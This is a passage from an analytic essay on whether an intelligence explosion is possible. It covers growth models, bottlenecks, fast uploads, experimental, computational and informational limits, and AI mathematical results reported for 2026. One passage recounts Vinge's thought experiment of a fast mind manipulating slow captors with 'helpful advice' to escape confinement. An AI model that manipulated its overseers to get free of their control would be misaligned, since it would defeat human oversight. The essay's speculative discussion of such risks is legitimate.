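Steady spending at rate R adds artificial researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as the research community grows. He set A so that human researchers alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes a little under five years if a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to all the human researchers. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21 with a hundredth.

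Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

His version fits recent hardware better than Yudkowsky's. Since the mid-2000s, chip makers have added transistors much faster than they have raised clock speeds, and extra transistors increase the number of minds one can run more than they increase the speed of each mind.

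### What would slow it down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that self-improvement would slow down long before machines became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that growth would then accelerate and keep accelerating.

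One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

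The figure for chips is less of a problem for the speed explosion than it seems. At one doubling every two years, that period contains 21 or 22 doublings, so each took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before. In Yudkowsky's loop, each doubling also makes the workers twice as fast, so each step would take 57 per cent (1.14/2) as long as the previous one, and infinitely many steps would take 4.7 years instead of 4. The loop keeps accelerating as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

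Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, he notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Designing a chip is mostly thinking, but someone also has to mine the materials and build the factories. If that physical work takes a tenth of the first two-year project and never gets faster, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks.

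| Assumption about the doublings | Time for 115 doublings |
|---|---|
| Each takes two years of the machines' own work | 4 years |
| Each takes 14 per cent more work than the last | 4.7 years |
| Each takes two years of work, a tenth of which never speeds up | 27 years |
| Each takes twice as much work as the last | 230 years |

A tenth is probably too low, since a chip plant alone can take years to build, though faster designers might also find quicker ways to build one. Any fixed delay, however small, eventually turns the explosion into exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. The economist Robin Hanson expects something like this for the economy. Hutter reports his estimates that it doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after that, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks superhuman machines might cut this to a month or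 even a week. Even at that rate, the economy would still be finite at every date.

Thorstad also attacks Chalmers' proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers supports it by arguing that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did. It is doubtful that there were many such people, but Thorstad's main objection is right, because one example cannot show that the thesis would hold for a hundred steps in a row.

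Uploads might get one large gain in speed. Bostrom suggests that programmers could speed up the first working emulation by simplifying its model of neurons. Thorstad finds this plausible but expects such gains to run out soon, and notes that Bostrom concedes this. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap indicates how large the gain could be. If the first upload modeled the chemistry inside each neuron, and programmers then found that modeling single neurons and synapses was enough, it would need only a ten-millionth of the computing power. This one-time saving would equal 23 doublings of hardware.

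### A threshold for runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to say exactly when feedback of this kind runs away. They consider a system whose capability I grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ. The exponent p is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

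T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting level. If the rate is never more than aIᵖ and p is 1 or less, this cannot happen in a finite time. With I₀ = 1 and a = 0.5 per year, the deadline is 2 years for p = 2 and 20 years for p = 1.1. Yudkowsky's loop has p = 2, because faster machines make larger gains in speed and also make them sooner. The rising difficulty of chip research lowers p to about 1.8, which is still well above the threshold.

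Jafari and colleagues then turn the limits of a data centre into a cap on growth.

1. Start with the power the site draws, and subtract what it loses in conversion and cooling.
2. Divide the rest by kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum, to get the largest number of bits the machines can erase per second.
3. Multiply by the most capability that processing one bit can add.
4. Do the same for the bits that memory and outside connections can deliver per second, and take the lowest of the three results. Call it φ.
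5. Capability can then grow no faster than Φ(I) × φ, where Φ(I) describes how much more a capable system gets out of the same hardware.

The theoretical limit that power places on computing speed is too loose to matter much. By Landauer's principle, a gigawatt at room temperature is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second, while H100 chips running on a gigawatt perform only about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Memory or communication would limit speed in practice, which is consistent with Dettmers's point about moving data.

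The theorem rules out runaway growth only if φ is firmly capped and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. If Φ grew as I², capability could still become infinite in these equations on a fixed supply of power and bandwidth, although this could not happen on real hardware, which has finitely many states. Capping power and bandwidth blocks a loop that depends on acquiring more hardware, but not one in which each software improvement makes the next one easier, at least until the improvements run out.

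The paper measures a system's capability by how close its errors on a set of benchmarks come to the lowest achievable level. This score has a maximum, so capability on this scale could never become infinite, whatever the value of p. The estimate of p also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If a system's score rises from 10 to 11 while its rate of improvement doubles, p is about 7. Adding 90 to every score changes nothing about the system but makes p about 70. Jafari and colleagues set the zero at a reference date that the user chooses, so a short run of data could give almost any value of p.

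### The fast-thinking dog

When Yudkowsky posted an early version of the speed explosion argument to a mailing list, Hanson objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that "computer power does not equal smartness". Later that day, another reply in the thread (1996) argued that the two don't have to be equal, because once computers are as intelligent as people, speed alone is enough.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that gains only speed does not become more intelligent. Yampolskiy points out that most IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. If we judge minds by how much they get done in a day, the faster mind is ahead. The harder question is whether speed would let it solve problems it otherwise could not.

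Speeding up a mind might not make it more intelligent. Vinge's example is a dog whose mind runs much faster but that still has no human insight after a thousand years. In Walsh's version, a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that processing power is not "pixie dust". Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training.

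Yampolskiy is less sure about the dog. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers who used different methods and took longer have had success with people whom others had given up on. A dog with thousands of years of lessons might therefore learn to play a decent game. He answers the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by citing some people who are missing much of their brain but have near-normal abilities. He also compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. He says the argument is speculation until someone tests a simulated dog.

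The comparison with the 286 weakens his argument. A slow processor with the right program and enough memory can recognise the same words as a fast one, only too late to be useful. Speed removes the delay, but someone still has to write the program. Chess computers also depended on suitable software written by programmers, and with it they played well on hardware far less powerful than a dog's brain. People with missing brain tissue still have human brain tissue, so their cases tell us little about dogs.

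A simple calculation shows what extra speed can do. Suppose that each year of work gives a mind a chance q of solving some problem, and that the years are independent. After N years, the chance that it has succeeded is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance of solving a problem in a year of work, is one in a million, a person will almost certainly die without solving it, but a million years of work would give a 63 per cent chance. A millionfold speed-up would fit those years into one. If q is zero, no amount of time helps. Vinge claims that q is zero for a dog attempting a human insight, while Yampolskiy claims that it may only be very small. For an upload, whether q is zero or just very small will depend on the problem. Running the upload faster increases N, the number of years of work it can do, while rewiring it, or perhaps just educating it better, could increase q.

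### Speeding up the mind, its world or both

A faster mind's gains also depend on what happens around it. Hutter considers several cases, in which an upload may live in a simulated world with others like it.

| What engineers change | What the mind gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mind and world run faster together | Nothing that it could notice from inside | Nothing |
| Only the mind runs faster | More thought before each decision | New information for each hour of thought |
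| Only the world runs faster | More information before each decision | Time to think about it |
| More minds, at the same speed | Colleagues | Nothing |

An uploaded mathematician who ran at a thousand times human speed, in a simulated office that ran equally fast, would do ten years of work in less than four days of outside time. Her ideas would be no better than those she would have had in ten years at normal speed, but people outside would get them much sooner. If she looked out at the real world, it would seem to move very slowly. Hutter adds that its people would seem slower to her but not dumber.

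Now suppose that only the mathematician runs faster, and she works with ordinary people outside. When they take an hour to answer her, she waits six weeks. She can think each question through much more carefully. Hutter regards this as a key part of intelligence and expects it to improve her decisions. But she also has to do more of her thinking without new information, and he suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can work out from a few facts.

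Speeding up the world but not the mathematician has the same effect as slowing her down. Her colleagues seem to answer at once, so she can base each decision on more information. This helps only while she has enough thinking time to use what they send her.

Adding more minds leaves each of them as limited as before, even if their algorithms improve. Hutter accepts that a larger society would invent things faster, and that one might call it more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear relation between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

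Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power led only to linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and that it would be implausible to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

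This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, but a linear gain may be larger than it sounds. As Walsh notes, exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale, and chess ratings use such a scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games, and one rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. Suppose that two players start with the same skill and that each doubling of thinking time adds 50 rating points. Speeding one of them up a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings, would add 1,000 rating points, and the slower player would then score about one point in 300 games.

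Extra speed helps only if the mind has a method that makes good use of the time. A person who doesn't know the rules of chess, for example, gains nothing from an extra hour per move. Hutter observes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer.

### Starting from a human mind

Supporters of uploading can reply that an upload would start as a human, not a dog. History gives this reply some support, since more time has led humans, at least, to ideas that nobody could have had 10,000 years ago. In about that time, people have gone from stone tools to quantum mechanics with brains that seem to have changed little. Dogs have lived alongside them throughout and have not developed science.

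But those ideas came from whole societies, with the help of writing, schools and experiments. One upload alone for a thousand years would be closer to a hermit than to a civilisation. A society of fast uploads is a better comparison, and its members would not need a different kind of mind. If speed gave such a society a thousand years of progress in pure mathematics within one year, outsiders would have to call it superhuman at mathematics, even if no member was cleverer than Turing.

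Yampolskiy mentions another reason some experts consider the human level special. With unlimited time and paper, a person can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. In principle, a human upload could therefore do whatever a more intelligent machine does by working through its program by hand. But at one operation per second, one second of a program that runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 32 million years. An upload running a million times faster than a person would still need 32 years. It would also need a copy of the program, and it might not understand the result. If quality superintelligence is defined as doing what no human mind could do at any speed, the definition should count only physically achievable speeds.

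Vinge thought that speed alone could make a mind dangerous. He imagines being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than he does, so that five years for him would be less than three minutes for them. He argues that over several years of his own time he would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

He also expected a mind like this to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A possible reason is that, at a million times human speed, it would experience about 19,000 years in one week, and no human brain has had to stay sane or keep its memories in order for even 150. To spend that long on one project, the mind would probably need changes to its memory and motivation. Starting a fresh copy for each of many shorter projects would avoid the problem, provided each copy could leave good notes for the next.

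### Learning, self-modification and copies

Uploads could spend their extra time learning. This answers part of Walsh's objection that intelligence takes years of experience, because a fast mind can have those years sooner. At a thousand times human speed, a five-year degree would take less than two days. The upload would have to be able to learn the subject from books, software or other uploads, since the outside world would not speed up. It would not need rewiring, but it could learn only what a human brain can learn.

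Self-modification, unlike a speedup, is meant to change the kind of mind. Yampolskiy distinguishes between buying more memory or faster processors, which makes a system perform better, and finding new algorithms, which can make it better at improving itself. Speed gives an upload more time to look for such algorithms but doesn't guarantee that it will find any.

Walsh doubts that self-improvement would be easy. People improve at a particular task much more easily than they improve at learning in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over the past century. His 2017 claim that deep learning had done nothing to improve itself is out of date, since METR estimates that help from AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The comparison with people is also not very close, because we cannot edit our own brains, test the result and go back to a saved version if it fails.

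An upload could read and edit its own code without understanding it well enough to know what to change. Yampolskiy points out that people can already read their own DNA but still don't understand how it makes them intelligent.

Trial and error offers a way around this. Evolution produced human brains without anyone understanding how they work, and a simulation could run a similar process much faster. At a million times normal speed, a million years of breeding would take one year. Engineers would need to supply random changes, a test of intelligence and enough hardware for a whole population, and many of the altered minds would presumably be damaged. If this worked, the extra speed would lead to qualitatively better minds. It could even produce Vinge's cleverly rewired dog, although it would no longer have a dog's mind.

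Many copies could also divide up the work. In the calculation above, a million copies working for one year count the same as one copy working for a million, as long as they try different things. But copies that start from the same state and receive the same information may all make the same mistakes. Copies also can't divide up steps that each depend on the one before. By the rule about bottlenecks, if such steps make up a tenth of a project, even a million copies can't finish it more than ten times faster than one copy could. Running each copy faster would shorten those steps too, so copies and speed are more useful together than either is alone.

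However, Solomonoff thought that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could have complete and rapid access to each other, while human scientists can share only what they can put into words. In an afterthought to the essay, he wrote that two experts would be better in one head than working in the same room.

He may be right, but copies of a faithful upload would be separate minds, like people in the same room. They would have to explain their ideas to each other in words, and none of them could grasp a concept too complicated for the original. To combine them into one mind, engineers would have to work out how to connect their memories and let them share half-formed thoughts. A thousandfold increase in speed would give the engineers, or the uploads themselves, more time to work on that problem, but it would not solve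 it.

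## Limits set by experiments, mathematics and missing information

Even if a redesigned upload could carry out any finite computation instantly, it would still have to wait for experimental results. It would also have no general method for solving some mathematical questions, and it could reason only from the facts it had. Critics conclude that a better mind would gain little on the problems that matter most.

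People who take superintelligence seriously accept that such limits exist. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it would mean for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Finite speed, energy, memory and communication |
| Real time | Waiting for experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as those on organisms, economies and societies |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are out of reach |
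| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements restrict what it can predict and control |
| Complexity theory | Some computations take too long |
| Logic | Some questions have no answer that a program can find |

They add that the list does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a full human brain. A limit counts against superintelligence only if it takes effect close to the human level. The physical ceilings do not, so the other five matter more.

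### Waiting for experiments

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used the term "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by thinking about existing data. That takes experiments, which have to wait for processes in living cells to run. Kelly accepted that AI would speed science up, but he expected the time needed for experiments to limit how fast it could advance.

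Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They write that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the outcomes. By the bottleneck rule, this waiting would limit the gain from faster thinking.

This assumes that a better mind would run the same experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 genes causes a disease. A laboratory can switch off any set of genes in a batch of cells, and after a month it learns whether the culprit was in the set. (Real cells would not survive losing hundreds of genes, so real experiments are messier.)

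- Testing one gene at a time takes about 500 months on average, or 42 years.
- Testing half of the remaining genes each time takes ten months.
- Running ten experiments at once takes one month. The laboratory numbers the genes in binary, and each experiment switches off the genes that have a 1 in a particular position. Together, the ten results give the culprit's number.
- If old data had already narrowed the search to 16 genes, four experiments would be enough.

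Good planning cuts the wait from decades to a month, but no mind could get an answer sooner, because one experiment takes a month. Any mind would also need at least ten yes-or-no results to be sure of finding one gene among 1,000 equally likely ones, since nine results can distinguish only 512 cases.

Medical trials also have a minimum size and a minimum length. If a drug has a dangerous side effect in one patient out of 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Those patients can all take the drug at the same time, so with enough money the trial need not last longer than one with 100 patients. But if the side effect takes ten years to appear, adding patients does not shorten the wait. Doctors could look for an early warning sign, such as a change in the blood, but someone would first have to wait to confirm that the sign predicts the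 harm.

Engineers can sometimes shorten an experiment. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming, so manufacturers test how plastics age by heating them. At 50°C above the normal temperature, ten years of ageing takes less than four months, provided the heat does not set off other reactions. Nobody can speed up changes in a patient or a society this way. To find out whether a nursery school programme raises people's earnings at age 40, researchers have to wait more than 35 years or rely on earlier signs.

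Simulation is the most ambitious way to avoid waiting for experiments. It works well when researchers know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, as in much of engineering. They usually lack both when simulating a new drug's effects on the human body. A simplified model of a patient contains only the mechanisms that somebody put into it, so it will probably miss a side effect that nobody has thought of. A model that followed every molecule might reveal it, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain alone at that level would take 10⁴³ operations per second.

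Old data can sometimes replace both simulation and experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to spend months or years working out one at a time. It learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that scientists had already measured, and it does not simulate the folding. This counts against Kelly, because existing data contained a great deal that people had missed. But those measurements had taken decades, and no comparable collection exists for most questions in biology.

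Kelly is right that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. But the delay depends on the subject, and a mind that needs fewer experiments than we do would still be ahead of us while waiting for results.

### Questions that no program can settle

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose that a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D never stops, D stops. H is wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a program can list them, there are statements about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

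These results rule out omniscience, even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. As far as anyone knows, they apply equally to people. (Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no program could prove, but this requires us to know that our own reasoning is consistent.)

Undecidability results also place no ceiling near the human level. Suppose a program H predicts whether other programs will stop, and it never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Another program, D, runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. Any answer from H would be wrong, so H gives none and D waits forever. Anyone who trusts H can therefore see that D never stops, and can add this answer to H to make a slightly better program. The improved program has its own D, so it can be improved in the same way, until memory runs out. These improvements are trivial,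 but they show that undecidability rules out a best possible computable mathematician.

### Problems that take too long

Many problems have a method that would work but takes too long. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a much faster method than trying them all.

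P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts think P does not equal NP.

If they are right, extra speed helps very little with the hardest problems. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The best exact methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities in the worst case, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

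Some critics think limits like these would keep AI close to the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, examines their argument. One critic, the novelist and former Microsoft engineer Ramez Naam, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He calculates that, on that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could do better just by copying itself.

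Naam's figure also seems to conflict with his starting point. If a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2, it has overcome a difficulty of 4. An AI twice as intelligent as the team should overcome a difficulty of 8 in the same time. Its successor would then have an intelligence of about 2.8, the square root of 8, which is 40 per cent more than its own. The next two generations would reach about 3.4 and 3.7. Under Naam's assumption, growth would therefore level off towards 4, or four times the intelligence of the whole team. Doubling the time or the hardware available to each generation would double that ceiling.

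Gwern's main reply is that statements about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By the worst-case formula, this would take about 10²⁵⁸⁵⁸ steps, far more than Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ for the whole universe so far. They succeeded because real maps have regularities that a clever program can use. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, a program had by 2007 found a route at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

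Some problems are hard even to approximate closely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that this makes it hard, for many optimisation problems, to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, but no fast method can guarantee 88 per cent unless P equals NP.

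This result still applies to the worst networks, and programs often do much better on ordinary ones. Approximation fails completely only when a nearly correct answer is useless. An encryption key with one wrong digit will not decrypt a message, and cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst one. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to read a well-encrypted message, even if it were far better than people at nearly everything else.

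Gwern also disputes the premise that a small advantage has only small effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest, which implies that it would score about 94 per cent against him. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The argument works well for contests, where being slightly better than a rival is enough, but someone who is slightly better at chemistry than everyone else may still fail to find a drug that cures a disease.

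### P versus NP in late 2026

The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger and more precise claim than "P does not equal NP". It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition lists a value for each of up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The hypothesis is that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

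The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published methods whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to n log log n/√(log n). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler disproof.

This has had no practical effect on solving such problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a problem that large. *Computational Complexity* adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and is far from a fast method for all of NP.

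P versus NP was still open at the start of December. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P does not equal NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point after Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP does not equal VNP, an analogous statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication. According to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, he now feels that a proof for P and NP is not far away. Fortnow disagrees, and on 3 December he advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

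Settling whether P equals NP would not determine how intelligent a machine can become. If P does not equal NP, the limit applies to both brains and computers, and machines could still be much better than people at finding good approximations. If P equals NP, the fast method might be as useless in practice as the new one for 3-SAT. It would change much only if it were practical. It could then find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a superintelligent mathematician.

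### Missing information

Even unlimited computing power cannot supply a fact that nobody has measured. The problem is worst in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every d days, that the measurements start with an error δ, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast is then useful for

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ) days.

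If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the forecast fails once the error has grown about a thousandfold, the forecast lasts ten days. An infinitely fast computer with the same measurements would also get ten days. Measurements a million times more accurate would add only 20 days. The real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz concluded in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements.

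That is a firm limit on prediction, and people may already be close to it. But a mind that cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a pencil balanced on its point will fall, but a machine that measures and corrects its tilt many times a second can keep it upright. A faster mind has an advantage because it can correct each error while it is still small. It also needs sensors and some means of acting, and providing these for the weather or an economy would be an enormous undertaking.

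### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have defined a measure on which intelligence has an upper limit even with unlimited computing. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is any computable world that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

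Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V(μ, π) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

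The ideal agent AIXI has the highest score. Michael Timothy Bennett criticised it for depending on a choice of machine.

1. It considers every program that could be producing what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. It works out the future reward that each possible plan would earn, averaged over all these programs, and takes the first action of the best plan.
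4. It observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else, and starts again.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will ever produce their next output, which Turing's theorem rules out. Genewein and colleagues note that computable approximations exist and improve with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep raising their score by equal amounts.

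AIXI also makes mistakes, even with infinite computing power. Suppose there are two equally simple worlds, each with two buttons. In one world the left button gives the full reward and the right button ends the game with nothing, and in the other the buttons are reversed. An agent that can't tell which world it is in will earn half the reward on average, whichever button it presses. AIXI learns as much as possible from each observation, but it still needs observations.

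On this measure, then, intelligence cannot be infinite. Hutter says that at face value this would make an intelligence explosion impossible, and he uses two games to show why it may not. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a perfect player would never lose. Many children learn to play that well, and no superintelligence could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but no existing machine can compute it, so players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has around 10⁴⁵ possible positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, so Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough to visit every position in chess but not in Go.

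People reach the maximum in one of these games and fall well short of it in the other, so knowing that a maximum exists isn't enough to work out where humans are on the scale. Until programs started beating world chess champions, people could only guess how much better than a champion a player could be. Nobody can calculate the human score on the Legg–Hutter scale, because it covers infinitely many environments and their weights are uncomputable.

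Even if someone could calculate the score, a small gap between two agents might be misleading. Suppose the shortest program for a world as complicated as ours had 1,000 bits. That world's weight in the score would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so going from complete failure to complete success there would change the score by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. An agent that succeeded in our world would probably do well in many others too, so the real difference would be larger. Hutter makes a similar point about competition, where a tiny lead in score might decide which agents survive.

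Hutter sees no good argument that humans are already close to the maximum possible intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and there is no obvious reason for the series to end with us. This is only an extrapolation, so evidence from particular fields is more useful.

### Proofs and patients

Mathematics is the best place to look for such evidence, because a mathematician needs no laboratory. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so an AI system can quickly test whether its proof is correct. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled or advanced many questions that had stumped human mathematicians for decades.

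| Question | Before autumn 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Open since 1859 | Proved |
| VP versus VNP | Open since the late 1970s | Proved different |
| Unique games conjecture | Open since 2002 | Proved |
| Exponential time hypothesis | A common assumption | Disproved |
| Fewest colours for the plane, if points one unit apart must differ | At least 5 | At least 6 |
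| Steps to multiply two n × n matrices | About n^2.37 | About n^2.25 |
| P versus NP | Open | Open |

The colouring result shows that the gain went beyond speed. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) had expected OpenAI's model to find its answer by a clever search for a larger network of points, the method behind the previous record. Instead, the model proved that any colouring with five colours would imply a more regular kind of colouring, and then that this regular kind cannot exist. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the core of the method with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. That is roughly as much text as a hundred books, which is a lot for one problem but far less than an exhaustive search would need.

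These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human mathematicians were already close to the ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is very far away. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release were under 10 per cent of those the company had given its AI, so the AI failed on more than 3,300. Some of those may be beyond any mind, and others may only need more time. The proofs about VP and VNP and about the Riemann hypothesis both appeared within seven weeks of that release.

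Medicine has moved much more slowly. The best-known test case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule that acts on it, and reported that this took about 18 months instead of the usual several years. Volunteers first took the drug in 2021, and the results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025. In the group of 18 who took the highest daily dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. These results are encouraging, but the groups are small, and only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works.

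This supports Kelly, since AI shortened the design work much more than the testing. But each patient in that trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Most of the years between the first volunteer and the published results went into earlier safety tests, approvals, recruitment and analysis, and better organisation could shorten much of that. The treatment period is harder to shorten because the lungs deteriorate slowly in this disease. Late-stage trials usually last a year, and even a superintelligence with a perfect drug would need a year to demonstrate a year's benefit.

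Regulators could choose to wait less if an AI's predictions about earlier drugs had nearly always been right. But somebody would first have to run the trials on those drugs and compare the results with the predictions.
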